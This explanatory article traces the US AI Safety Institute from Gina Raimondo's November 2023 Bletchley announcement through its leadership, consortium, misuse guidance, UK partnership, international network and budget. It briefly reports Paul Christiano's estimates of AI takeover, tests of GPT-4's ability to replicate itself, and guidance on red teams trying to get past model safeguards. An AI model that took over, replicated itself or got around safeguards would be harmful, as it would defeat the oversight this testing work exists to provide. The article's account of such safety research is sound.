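# The US AI Safety Institute: what Gina Raimondo announced at Bletchley Park and what was built

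## What Raimondo announced on 1 November 2023

The US AI Safety Institute was a US government body set up to evaluate advanced artificial intelligence and to develop standards and tools for others to do the same. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced it on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park in England. It was housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of her department. It was renamed in June 2025 and again later.

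How much of Raimondo's announcement the government carried out depends on exactly what she announced, which is hard to separate from other events that week. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the same institute in London on the same day, in different words. Two days earlier, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order that gave NIST much of the work. The governments at the summit also issued a declaration on 1 November whose aims overlap with the institute's, so the institute can look like the American response to it.

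### The summit and its declaration

Britain convened the two-day summit, the first of its kind, to work out next steps for the safe development of the most advanced AI, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union.

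The UK Government's text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), is mostly about "frontier" AI. It defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, so a model that qualified in 2023 does not qualify now. The definition also includes some narrower systems with harmful capabilities. The signatories were worried about deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

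In a passage near the end that bears directly on the institute, the governments wrote that their agenda would include "appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and developing relevant public sector capability". An evaluation metric is an agreed way of scoring a model, for instance on how much it helps someone break into a computer network. Public sector capability means a government has its own people and equipment for such work and does not have to rely on a company's claims. The governments also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

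The declaration is not legally binding and does not require any government to set up an institute. Each country sets its own policies, and the governments acknowledged that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and law. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, on the companies that build frontier models.

### What the executive order had already asked for

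NIST is a measurement and standards agency and does not regulate AI companies. It had roughly 3,400 employees in early 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Its best-known AI work before the summit was the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which NIST (2023) described as a voluntary resource for organisations that want to manage the risks of their AI systems.

On 30 October 2023 Biden gave the agency much more work. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) contains 36 pages of instructions to federal agencies, and Raimondo's announcement repeats several of those addressed to the Commerce Department.

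Section 4.1 of the executive order contains NIST's main tasks. Within 270 days, by late July 2024, NIST was to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely, including a companion to its risk framework that would cover generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). It was to start work on benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, with a focus on harmful abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. It was also to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to help make testbeds available.

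Section 4.2 had more force. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security or public health. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to report how they protected their models from theft and how the models had performed in red-team tests. They were to base those tests on NIST's guidance once it existed, so NIST's voluntary guidelines would have been used in a compulsory reporting scheme. The companies would do this testing themselves, and Biden did not tell NIST to test their models.

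Section 4.5 of the order also required the department to report within 240 days on ways to authenticate digital content and to label or detect synthetic content, and then to develop guidance. Section 11(b) required it to lead work with allies on international AI standards, with a plan due in 270 days. The whole order was "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning that it depended on funding from Congress.

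### The seven promises

Two texts of 1 November set out what the Commerce Department undertook to do. One is Raimondo's speech, in the US Department of Commerce's *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The other is the press release, the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). They overlap without being identical, and between them they contain seven promises:

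1. **An AI safety institute at NIST.** Speech and press release.
2. **Standards for safety, security and testing.** Speech and press release. In both, the institute is to "facilitate the development" of standards, which is less than writing them.
3. **Testing environments for known and emerging risks.** Speech and press release. The speech has the environments serving to evaluate both kinds of risk "at the frontier"; in the press release they are for researchers.
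4. **Standards for authenticating AI-generated content.** Press release only. Here the institute is to "develop" the standards.
5. **A consortium with academia, industry and non-profit organisations.** Speech only. The press release has a general line about working with outside partners.
6. **A formal partnership with the UK's AI Safety Institute.** Speech only. The press release has the two institutes aligning and coordinating their work.
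7. **Wider international cooperation.** Speech and press release. Raimondo spoke of sharing information, collaborating on research and "ultimately policy alignment across the globe"; the department wrote of working with similar institutes in allied and partner nations.

The text of the speech is the prepared version, and Raimondo added to it when she spoke. *US to launch its own AI safety institute*, a Reuters report (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023), quoted her telling the audience that she would "almost certainly be calling on many of you" to join the consortium, and that the private sector "must step up". Her prepared text gave no budget, staff number or deadline for any of its promises.

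The announcements were less clear about whether the institute would test models itself. Raimondo promised environments for testing. The department went a little further, saying the institute would lead the government's efforts on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The White House made the plainest commitment in a fact sheet of the same day, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), which listed "conducting evaluations including red-teaming" among the institute's tasks. A test facility used only by others would have satisfied Raimondo's wording but not the White House's.

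The White House also described a broader purpose for the institute than Raimondo did. It said the institute would write technical guidance for regulators on watermarking, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy. Raimondo's speech to the summit was about the dangers of the most advanced AI and mentioned none of these. Harris, in her own speech, asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan is not "existential for him", and argued that AI safety must cover the full range of harms.

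### Raimondo or Harris?

Press reports disagree about who announced the institute. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* credits Harris with the announcement and places her speech at Bletchley Park. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) attributes the institute to the Commerce Department and NIST.

Harris announced the institute in a speech in London, not at the summit. The White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the location as the US Embassy and the start time as 1:43 p.m. Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, put the audience at around 250 and the end of the speech at 1:59 p.m. According to the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (2023), issued the week before, Harris did not plan to go to Bletchley Park until 2 November.

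Raimondo probably spoke before Harris. The Reuters report on her speech is timestamped 7:20 a.m., with no time zone. If that is US Eastern time, it was 11:20 a.m. in London, more than two hours before Harris spoke. Before either speech, Hughes (2023) had already reported at 9:22 a.m., in *Vice president Harris sets out measures to limit risk*, that the White House was setting up an institute to work alongside the British one. MacAskill, in a Reuters preview, expected Harris to make the announcement and noted that some Conservatives suspected Washington of trying to overshadow Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's summit. British officials denied it.

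This is best described as a single announcement that the administration made through two people, with Raimondo making it at Bletchley. However, the two used different tenses. Harris said that she and Biden "have established" the institute, while Raimondo said that the United States "will create" it. The department's press release also used the future tense. Raimondo's version fits the evidence better, because the day after, NIST was still calling for participants in the consortium that it described as a core element of the institute.

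### In what sense it followed from Bletchley

Raimondo announced the institute on the day the governments agreed to the declaration, so it cannot have been a response to the declaration in the ordinary sense. American officials may well have seen a draft and planned with it in mind, but neither Raimondo's prepared speech nor the White House fact sheet refers to the declaration. Raimondo gave a domestic reason for the institute, which was "to fulfill priorities of the Executive Order".

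Biden's executive order did not create the AI Safety Institute or mention one. The nearest thing is a line in the opening principles, where Biden wrote that safe AI requires "policies, institutions, and, as appropriate, other mechanisms" for testing systems and reducing their risks before use. He did provide for other new bodies in the order. He established a White House AI Council, told the Department of Homeland Security to form an AI Safety and Security Board, and asked the National Science Foundation for at least four new AI research institutes. According to the headline of the Commerce Department's press release, the department was acting "At the Direction of President Biden", but any direction he gave to create the institute is not in the order.

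*Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, an explainer by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also says the institute was "not a direct output" of the order and that NIST housed it under longstanding Commerce authorities. President Donald Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 therefore did not in itself undo the institute, as Fortune noted. However, a year after the order was issued, the US Department of Commerce had listed setting up the institute among its work to carry out the order. Both descriptions can be true, since Biden set the tasks and his administration chose the institute to carry them out.

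Comparing the seven promises with the order and the declaration shows how much each could have contributed.

| Promise | In Executive Order 14110 | In the Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Institute at NIST | No institute; tasks for the Commerce Secretary and NIST | Public sector capability |
| Standards for safety, security and testing | Guidelines and benchmarks, section 4.1 | Evaluation metrics |
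| Testing environments | Testbeds, section 4.1 | Tools for safety testing |
| Standards for authenticating AI content | Report and guidance, section 4.5 | Concern about deceptive content, but no task |
| Consortium | Nothing | General call for companies, academia and civil society to take part |
| Partnership with the UK institute | Nothing specific | Support for bilateral research collaboration |
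| Wider international cooperation | Work with allies on standards, section 11(b) | International research network |

The Bletchley Declaration's call for metrics, testing tools and a government body able to use them comes close to describing the institute. Raimondo's promises match the executive order more closely where the order covers them, because it assigns the work to a named official, usually with a date. The institute itself, the consortium and the British partnership have no counterpart in the order, and these were the new promises on 1 November. The partnership needed the summit, or at least a British institute to partner with, which Sunak had announced only the week before.

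The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair from the second day, is closer to the institute's later work than the declaration is. It covers pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it. Sunak argued for this in a UK Government press release, saying that only the companies had tested new models until then, and that nobody should rely on them to "mark their own homework". The statement describes a session with the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The United States took part, but China is not listed.

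According to the chair's account of the discussion, the governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that frontier models are externally evaluated before and after deployment. Each government would focus on models developed in its own country, which for the United States meant those of most of the companies in the room. The governments also planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own testing capacity and to share results where they safely could. Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* reported at the time that the agreement on testing was voluntary. The chair named only the British institute as a contribution to the effort. A day earlier, Raimondo had not promised that her institute would see any model before its release.

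Raimondo followed through on one promise she made at Bletchley, to establish a formal partnership with the British institute. The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, which the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* described as "following through on commitments made at the AI Safety Summit". In the department's *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo* at the signing, she referred specifically to her own commitment to the partnership.

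## What the government's own record shows was set up

By January 2025 the government had appointed a director and six other leaders for the institute and recruited more than 290 organisations to its consortium. It had also published a strategy and two drafts of guidance for AI developers, signed a partnership with Britain and become chair of an international network. Most of the evidence comes from press releases and notices in which the Commerce Department and NIST announced each step. These are good evidence that the appointments and signings took place, since a false claim would have been easy to expose, but much weaker evidence of the work's quality, because the department was describing its own performance.

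### The first leaders

Raimondo named the institute's first two leaders on 7 February 2024, three months after Bletchley. The opening paragraph of the US Department of Commerce's press release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, describes the institute both as something that "will be established" at NIST and as something that "was established" there.

Elizabeth Kelly became director, running the institute and coordinating its work with the rest of government. She had trained in law and social policy and came from the White House National Economic Council, where she was a special assistant to the president and, in the department's words, "a driving force behind the domestic components" of Executive Order 14110. Elham Tabassi, a senior NIST scientist who had led the development of the AI Risk Management Framework, became chief technology officer. She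 took charge of the technical programmes, including research, guidance and evaluations of large language models.

Raimondo added five people to the institute on 16 April 2024. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, would "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models", focusing on capabilities that matter to national security. This settled whether the institute would test models itself, which Raimondo had left open at Bletchley.

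The other four had less technical jobs. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was to shape the institute's strategy and explain it to outsiders. He directed the AI division of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and had managed research programmes for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Mara Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, had managed internal operations for 300 staff at another Commerce agency. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist on leave, was to lead the institute's dealings with civil society. Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, came from the White House science office and had earlier worked on NIST's risk framework.

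Four of the seven came from government posts. Christiano was the only one whose official biography included work at a company that builds frontier models, and his appointment was the one people disputed.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

In March 2024, before the department had confirmed Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over it. The report relied on "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation. Raimondo had reportedly chosen Christiano herself, and one source alleged that he had been rushed through the hiring process without anyone knowing.

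NIST employees reportedly feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruists try to work out, from evidence and reason, how to do the most good, and longtermists give priority to the long-term future of humanity. Many people in both groups worry about an AI catastrophe, and their critics think this draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties had already complained to NIST about a lack of transparency over planned research grants connected with the institute. One possible recipient was the RAND Corporation, a think tank with links to effective altruism.

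The resignation story is hard to assess. VentureBeat did not say that either source worked at NIST, and it did not say how many people were threatening to leave, so the story could describe two unhappy employees or a large group. Someone inside the agency would have had good reason to stay vague, so these gaps do not show that the report was false, but they make the headline's word "revolt" look too strong.

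No resignations over the appointment are publicly known. An Ars Technica article published after the April announcement, and reproduced on NewsBlur, found no public statement from any NIST employee considering resigning. The Commerce Department does not comment on its staffing, so some employees may have left quietly. Christiano stayed for more than two years after the dispute, then returned to run his former non-profit in August 2026.

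That non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, studies how to keep AI systems' aims in line with human interests. Christiano's work there and at OpenAI covered much of what the institute needed its head of AI safety to do. At the center, he started an evaluation project that became METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models. In 2023 the center helped to test OpenAI's GPT-4 and judged it "ineffective" at replicating itself without human help. Before that, Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

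Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists similarly told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that Biden had given NIST. But he also had some sympathy for the worried staff. He said NIST was used to "methodical measurement research", and that evaluating hypothetical risks from general-purpose models was "uncharted territory" for it.

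Much of the press coverage was about a single number. Ars Technica wrote that Christiano was known for predicting a "50 percent chance" that AI development could end in "doom". The number comes from a 2023 podcast, in which Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most people at 10–20 percent. He then said that the overall chance of doom might be "50-50" shortly after AI systems reach human level. In a post on the forum LessWrong he separated the outcomes:

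| Outcome | His estimate | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% additional deaths; 15% other causes, such as a permanent dystopia |

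By "powerful" AI, Christiano meant AI able to make human labour obsolete. "50 percent" is a fair rounding of his broadest estimate, 46 percent, but a reader could easily take it as the chance that everyone dies. Most people survive in more than half of that 46 percent. Christiano also told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that only the 15 percent estimate had much to do with his day job.

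The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru accused Christiano of pulling "random numbers" out of nowhere, and he had not claimed that they came from a calibrated model. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected less to Christiano than to the executive order, which in her view had directed NIST "to worry about these fantasy scenarios". Her criticism seems better directed than the one about his affiliations, because Biden had given NIST the work on dangerous capabilities months before Raimondo chose anyone to do it, and a different head of AI safety would have had the same instructions.

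### The consortium

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) explains how organisations could join the consortium. Each sent a letter of interest describing its expertise and what it could contribute, and NIST chose among complete letters on a first come, first served basis. Members then signed a cooperative research and development agreement with NIST. They also paid $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*. NIST had received more than 600 letters by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023).

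Raimondo launched the consortium on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 members. NIST's list of them includes most of the best-known American AI developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and AI safety research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. It also includes JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, Northrop Grumman, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the New York Public Library and the tractor maker Deere. NIST had assembled the broad mix of companies, universities and non-profits that Raimondo described at Bletchley. But because entry was so open, the long membership list is little evidence of how much anyone contributed.

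The 2023 notice gave the consortium nine tasks, including writing guidelines and benchmarks, improving red-teaming, developing tools for authenticating digital content and ensuring "the availability of testing environments". Work in smaller groups seems to have started slowly. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS at the end of July, Kelly said the institute had "just launched task forces" on subjects including biosecurity, safeguards and the use of NIST's risk framework. The consortium had 280 members by then.

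The members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. The clearest account of what they had done is NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, which reports more than 290 members and five areas of work: generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security. Testing environments were not among the five, although evaluation and red-teaming might well require them.

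Members presented three pieces of work at the meeting:

- findings on a voluntary template that organisations could use to report how they manage the risks of generative AI
- ideas for improving tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology
- an assessment of the difficulties in protecting models against deliberate misuse

These outputs can be traced to the consortium with the most confidence. They show that some members did real work on relevant problems, but NIST described presentations and "key takeaways", not finished standards or tools. The consortium may also have influenced the institute's guidance, as Kelly hoped it would, but its share cannot be identified because NIST credited comments on that guidance to industry, academic and civil society experts in general.

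FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* was harsher in May 2026, reporting that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This is slightly overstated, given the account of the December meeting, but one web page is little documentation for a body of that size. NIST had said in 2023 that the work would be "open and transparent".

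The consortium also appears to have stalled after that meeting. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, gave it a stronger focus on innovation and adoption, and announced six task groups, including the earlier chemical and biological security group, which NIST said it was "restarting". Two months later, NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026". The new terms limit what members may say publicly about the consortium to a short approved statement, although they may repost NIST's announcements.

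### The strategy and the guidance

Raimondo published a strategic vision for the institute on 21 May 2024, as a second international AI summit opened in Seoul. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarises the vision's two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The vision's three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support the institutions and communities working on the subject.

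The institute's goals were broad enough to cover almost any activity, but its planned activities were more specific. It would test advanced models, write guidelines on evaluating models and reducing their risks, and carry out technical research. It had also established a presence in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly to recruit staff.

Kelly clarified the institute's scope in an interview with CSIS, saying that existing regulators could deal with AI in lending or hiring while the institute concentrated on the frontier models that such products are built on. That scope is narrower than the one the White House described in November 2023, and closer to Raimondo's speech than to Harris's.

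The institute's most substantial publication was guidance on preventing people from misusing powerful models. It released a first draft in late July 2024, at the executive order's 270-day deadline. At the same time, NIST released several other documents the order required, including the final version of the generative AI companion to its risk framework. Kelly expected to finish the misuse guidance by the end of the year. Instead, the institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, and invited comments until 15 March.

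The second draft, the US AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers a model from planning to public use. Before training a model, the developer should forecast what it will be able to do from similar models already in use. The developer should then write "threat profiles", each setting out who might misuse the model, the steps they would have to complete, where the model would help and what harm could follow. For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

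The relevant measure in these estimates is marginal risk, the risk that the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A model that only repeats instructions that are easy to find elsewhere adds little. It may add a lot if it helps a beginner through a difficult step in making a weapon, though the beginner would still need materials and equipment.

The institute recommended that the developer next plan its safeguards and protect the model from theft. If the model's safety depends on secrecy, the developer should develop it only once the risk of theft is low enough, and adjust or halt development if that risk rises. Before release, the developer should test for dangerous capabilities and have a red team try to get around the safeguards. Testers should try to get the model's best performance, because a weak test could miss what a determined attacker would find. The red team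 should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. After release, the developer should watch for misuse, respond to it, and disclose how it manages these risks.

All of this is voluntary, and developers can meet the objectives in whatever way they "deem appropriate and proportionate". The institute acknowledged that following its advice could not guarantee that nobody would misuse a model. It also said that safeguards are often brittle and that results from tests run with few resources may not hold up under realistic conditions. Kelly agreed with her interviewer that customers could still give the guidance some force, for instance if a bank asked an AI company whether it followed the recommended practices before buying its product. The executive order's reporting scheme was compulsory, but another Commerce agency was in charge of it, and Kelly said in July 2024 that the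 scheme's rules were not final.

The institute made considerable changes between the drafts. It had received comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It added appendices on testing methods, on chemical and biological risks and on cybersecurity, put more emphasis on marginal risk, and adapted the advice for developers of open models. These changes are reasonable evidence that the consultation was genuine, but there is no comparable evidence here that any developer changed its behaviour as a result.

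The guidance covers deliberate misuse by people, including weapons development, cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent. It does not cover AI takeover, a risk Christiano had estimated. It gives little support to the fear that his appointment would turn NIST towards speculative scenarios, though one document cannot show what the institute's staff worked on day to day.

Raimondo's department had also promised standards for authenticating AI-generated content. In November 2024 the institute released the final version of a report on synthetic content, which describes voluntary approaches to problems such as impersonation and fraud. The report is useful groundwork for a standard but does not set one.

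### Britain and the international network

The partnership with Britain is the easiest of the Bletchley promises to check. Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a partnership memorandum on 1 April 2024. In remarks that the US Department of Commerce published, Raimondo called it the "culmination" of her Bletchley commitment.

The memorandum was meant to give the two countries "a more detailed basis" for working together, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). In a written statement to the UK Parliament (2024), Donelan said the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, collaborate on technical research and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The US Department of Commerce also listed staff exchanges. The two institutes later tested models together.

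Wider cooperation took longer, with Raimondo announcing plans for a network of AI safety institutes at the time of the Seoul summit. Kelly said its purpose was to "bring the nerds together", so technical staff could share research and agree on how to test models. If countries measured safety the same way, companies would not have to satisfy different tests in each one. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that Italy and Germany had been possible members, but Kenya took the last place before the first meeting.

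The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met for the first time in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The members agreed on a mission statement and on six qualities a risk assessment should have, including transparency and reproducibility. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) is the fullest official account.

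Before the meeting, specialists from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had also led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model makes things up about material it has been given. The test was a pilot, meant to improve testing methods more than to judge the model. Its most useful finding was that small differences in method can change the results, which is a good reason to have such a network.

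The largest figure in the fact sheet is the "more than $11 million" that governments and philanthropic funders had committed to research on the risks of synthetic content. The pledges add up to about $11.3 million, counting one year each of South Korea's four-year commitment and Australia's annual one. The American share was $3.8 million from USAID, the foreign aid agency, for work on safe and responsible AI in partner countries, of which synthetic content was only one part. None of the money came from the institute.

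On the same occasion, the government announced a domestic taskforce on testing AI for national security risks. The institute would lead the taskforce, whose members would come from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. This gave the institute formal access to expertise that NIST did not have, particularly on nuclear and biological weapons. The fact sheet describes what the taskforce would make possible but does not report any tests it had done.

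The International Network of AI Safety Institutes continued its work on synthetic content after the November meeting in San Francisco, though apparently without American backing. Its *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*, written after the meeting, names nine supporters, all the original members except the United States. The omission may reflect the change of administration in January 2025.

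## What Congress paid for and what it left unsettled

Raimondo announced the institute without a budget. Fiscal year 2024 had begun a month before the summit, on 1 October 2023, but Congress had not yet passed a budget for the year. NIST was running on temporary funding that included no money for an AI safety institute.

### Ten million dollars

The first request came from two Democratic senators, Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Mike Rounds. In a letter dated 5 January 2024, they urged the senators who draft NIST's budget to include $10 million for the institute. They understood that NIST would use the money to hire experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation, form a joint research centre and support the consortium. They called it "initial funding", so it was not their estimate of the institute's full-size cost.

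In March 2024 Congress allowed NIST to spend "up to $10 million" on the institute, but set no minimum. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a set of slides from June 2024, describes the $10 million as a "reprogramming" of NIST's base research funding, so every dollar for the institute came out of NIST's other research. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, called it a "strong down payment" in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*, which wrongly suggests that the money was new.

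That research budget was already shrinking. NIST's total budget fell by 10.3 percent in fiscal year 2024, and Szakal's figures show where the cuts fell:

| NIST budget, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | 890.5 | 857.2 | −33.3 |
| NIST's own buildings | 130.0 | 87.8 | −42.2 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0 |
| Outside projects chosen by Congress | 394.8 | 303.0 | −91.8 |
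| Total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | −167.3 |

The 10 percent figure somewhat overstates the damage to NIST, because more than half of the cut was to money that NIST only passes on to outside projects. Excluding those projects, the cut was about 6 percent. Even so, the laboratories lost $33 million and had to fund the institute from what was left.

NIST director Laurie Locascio described the effects of the budget cut to the House Science Committee on 22 May 2024, the day after Raimondo published the institute's strategy. NIST was spending $6 million on the institute, according to FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024). Locascio said that NIST was on track to meet the deadlines in the executive order, but that it would be "very, very tough" to continue without more money for the institute. She also said that the cut had forced NIST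 to freeze hiring and take on fewer students and postdocs, according to Taylor's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024). The committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, praised NIST's AI work but worried that its new duties would take attention from its core programmes, a reasonable concern given that the institute's money came from those programmes' budget.

In July, the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology, gave the institute $10 million for evaluation tools, model testing, guidance and research, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). This money from outside the normal budget was as much as Congress had allowed for the whole year, but Representative Haley Stevens, a Democrat, called it a "one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support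 AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. She and the Republican Jay Obernolte had asked for an extra $10 million in the last regular budget and had not got it.

### What NIST asked for in 2025

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) gives a better idea of what the agency thought the work would cost. NIST asked for an additional $47.7 million and 44 positions, which would have raised spending on the programme from $35 million to $82.7 million and its positions from 28 to 72.

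The $47.7 million covered the institute as well as wider AI research, technical guidance, testing infrastructure and help for organisations using the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST gave no separate figure for the institute. Locascio's written testimony, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* (2024), put the amount for the executive order and the institute together at $50 million. The budget submission is the better source because it itemises the increase. Salaries for the new staff would have taken about $4.3 million in the first year, while more than $27 million would have gone on grants and research contracts.

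NIST also forecast that it would evaluate three benchmarks on newly developed AI testbeds in 2025, rising to twelve in 2029, if it received the increase, and none in any year if it did not. NIST was asking for money and had a reason to make the alternative look bleak, so the forecast of zero should not be taken too literally. Still, four months after Raimondo promised testing environments at Bletchley, her department told Congress that it could not evaluate any benchmarks on new testbeds without more money.

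Congress did not provide it. The Senate's budget committee proposed funding NIST's request in full, according to Robusto's memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*. More than 90 groups supported the request, including OpenAI, Palantir and the American Civil Liberties Union. The House committee proposed $83.5 million less than the request for NIST as a whole, though its bill would have increased research funding, according to a U.S. Congress report on the bill. The two chambers never settled the difference. Instead, in a law of 15 March 2025, they extended the previous year's arrangements to the end of September 2025. This kept both the $10 million ceiling and the cut to NIST, according to a joint letter from the advocacy group Public Knowledge and other organisations (2025).

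### How small the institute was

The institute could receive up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024, or 0.7 percent of NIST's $1.46 billion budget. Its British counterpart had £100 million ($127 million) in public funding, around ten times as much, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). TIME did not say how many years that money covered. If it was more than one, the annual gap was smaller.

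In 2026, the British body, by then called the AI Security Institute, listed its funding as £66 million per financial year. The American institute's annual funding was still $10 million, about one-eighth as much, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The gap looks wider still relative to the size of each country's AI industry, as the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) argued, since the United States invests far more in AI than any other country with such an institute.

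The small budget mattered more because NIST was poorly equipped. In March 2024 the Washington Post reported that NIST's campuses in Maryland and Colorado had black mould, leaks, floods, repeated blackouts, unreliable internet and too few staff. According to a summary by Daily Caller News Foundation, the Post interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former employees and Biden administration officials, some of whom spoke anonymously because they were not authorised to talk to the press. The summary quotes two former officials by name, one of them an acting director of NIST, and both had left in 2018.

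Official evidence supports the Post's account of the buildings. Locascio told Congress that roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars, and cited a National Academies estimate that about 63 percent of NIST's research facilities failed federal standards. AIP, a physics organisation that reports on science policy, gave more details from the National Academies study, including a power outage that destroyed a $6 million electron microscope.

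It is less clear that any of this affected the institute. The White House replied that NIST did none of its AI work in the buildings the Post described. That is plausible, because testing a language model takes computers and skilled people rather than laboratory space. The shortage of staff probably mattered more. The Post also reported that Amazon was contributing $5 million in computing resources and Microsoft was offering teams of engineers. Amazon's contribution would be hard to turn down on a budget of $10 million, but some people in the field worried that such help would give large companies too much influence over the institute.

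### The law that Congress did not pass

Congress gave the institute an appropriation but no authorization. An appropriation lets an agency spend money, usually for a year, while an authorization establishes a body in law and gives it duties. Raimondo had set up the institute under her department's existing powers, so a later secretary could rename it, change its mission or close it without asking Congress. In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum that gave the institute the job of testing new frontier models, but a later president could withdraw that.

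Senators from both parties tried to fix this. In April 2024 Cantwell and Young, with the Republican Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat John Hickenlooper, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. According to the sponsors' announcement, quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), the bill would formally establish the institute at NIST to develop voluntary guidelines and standards, and would create new testbeds. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July.

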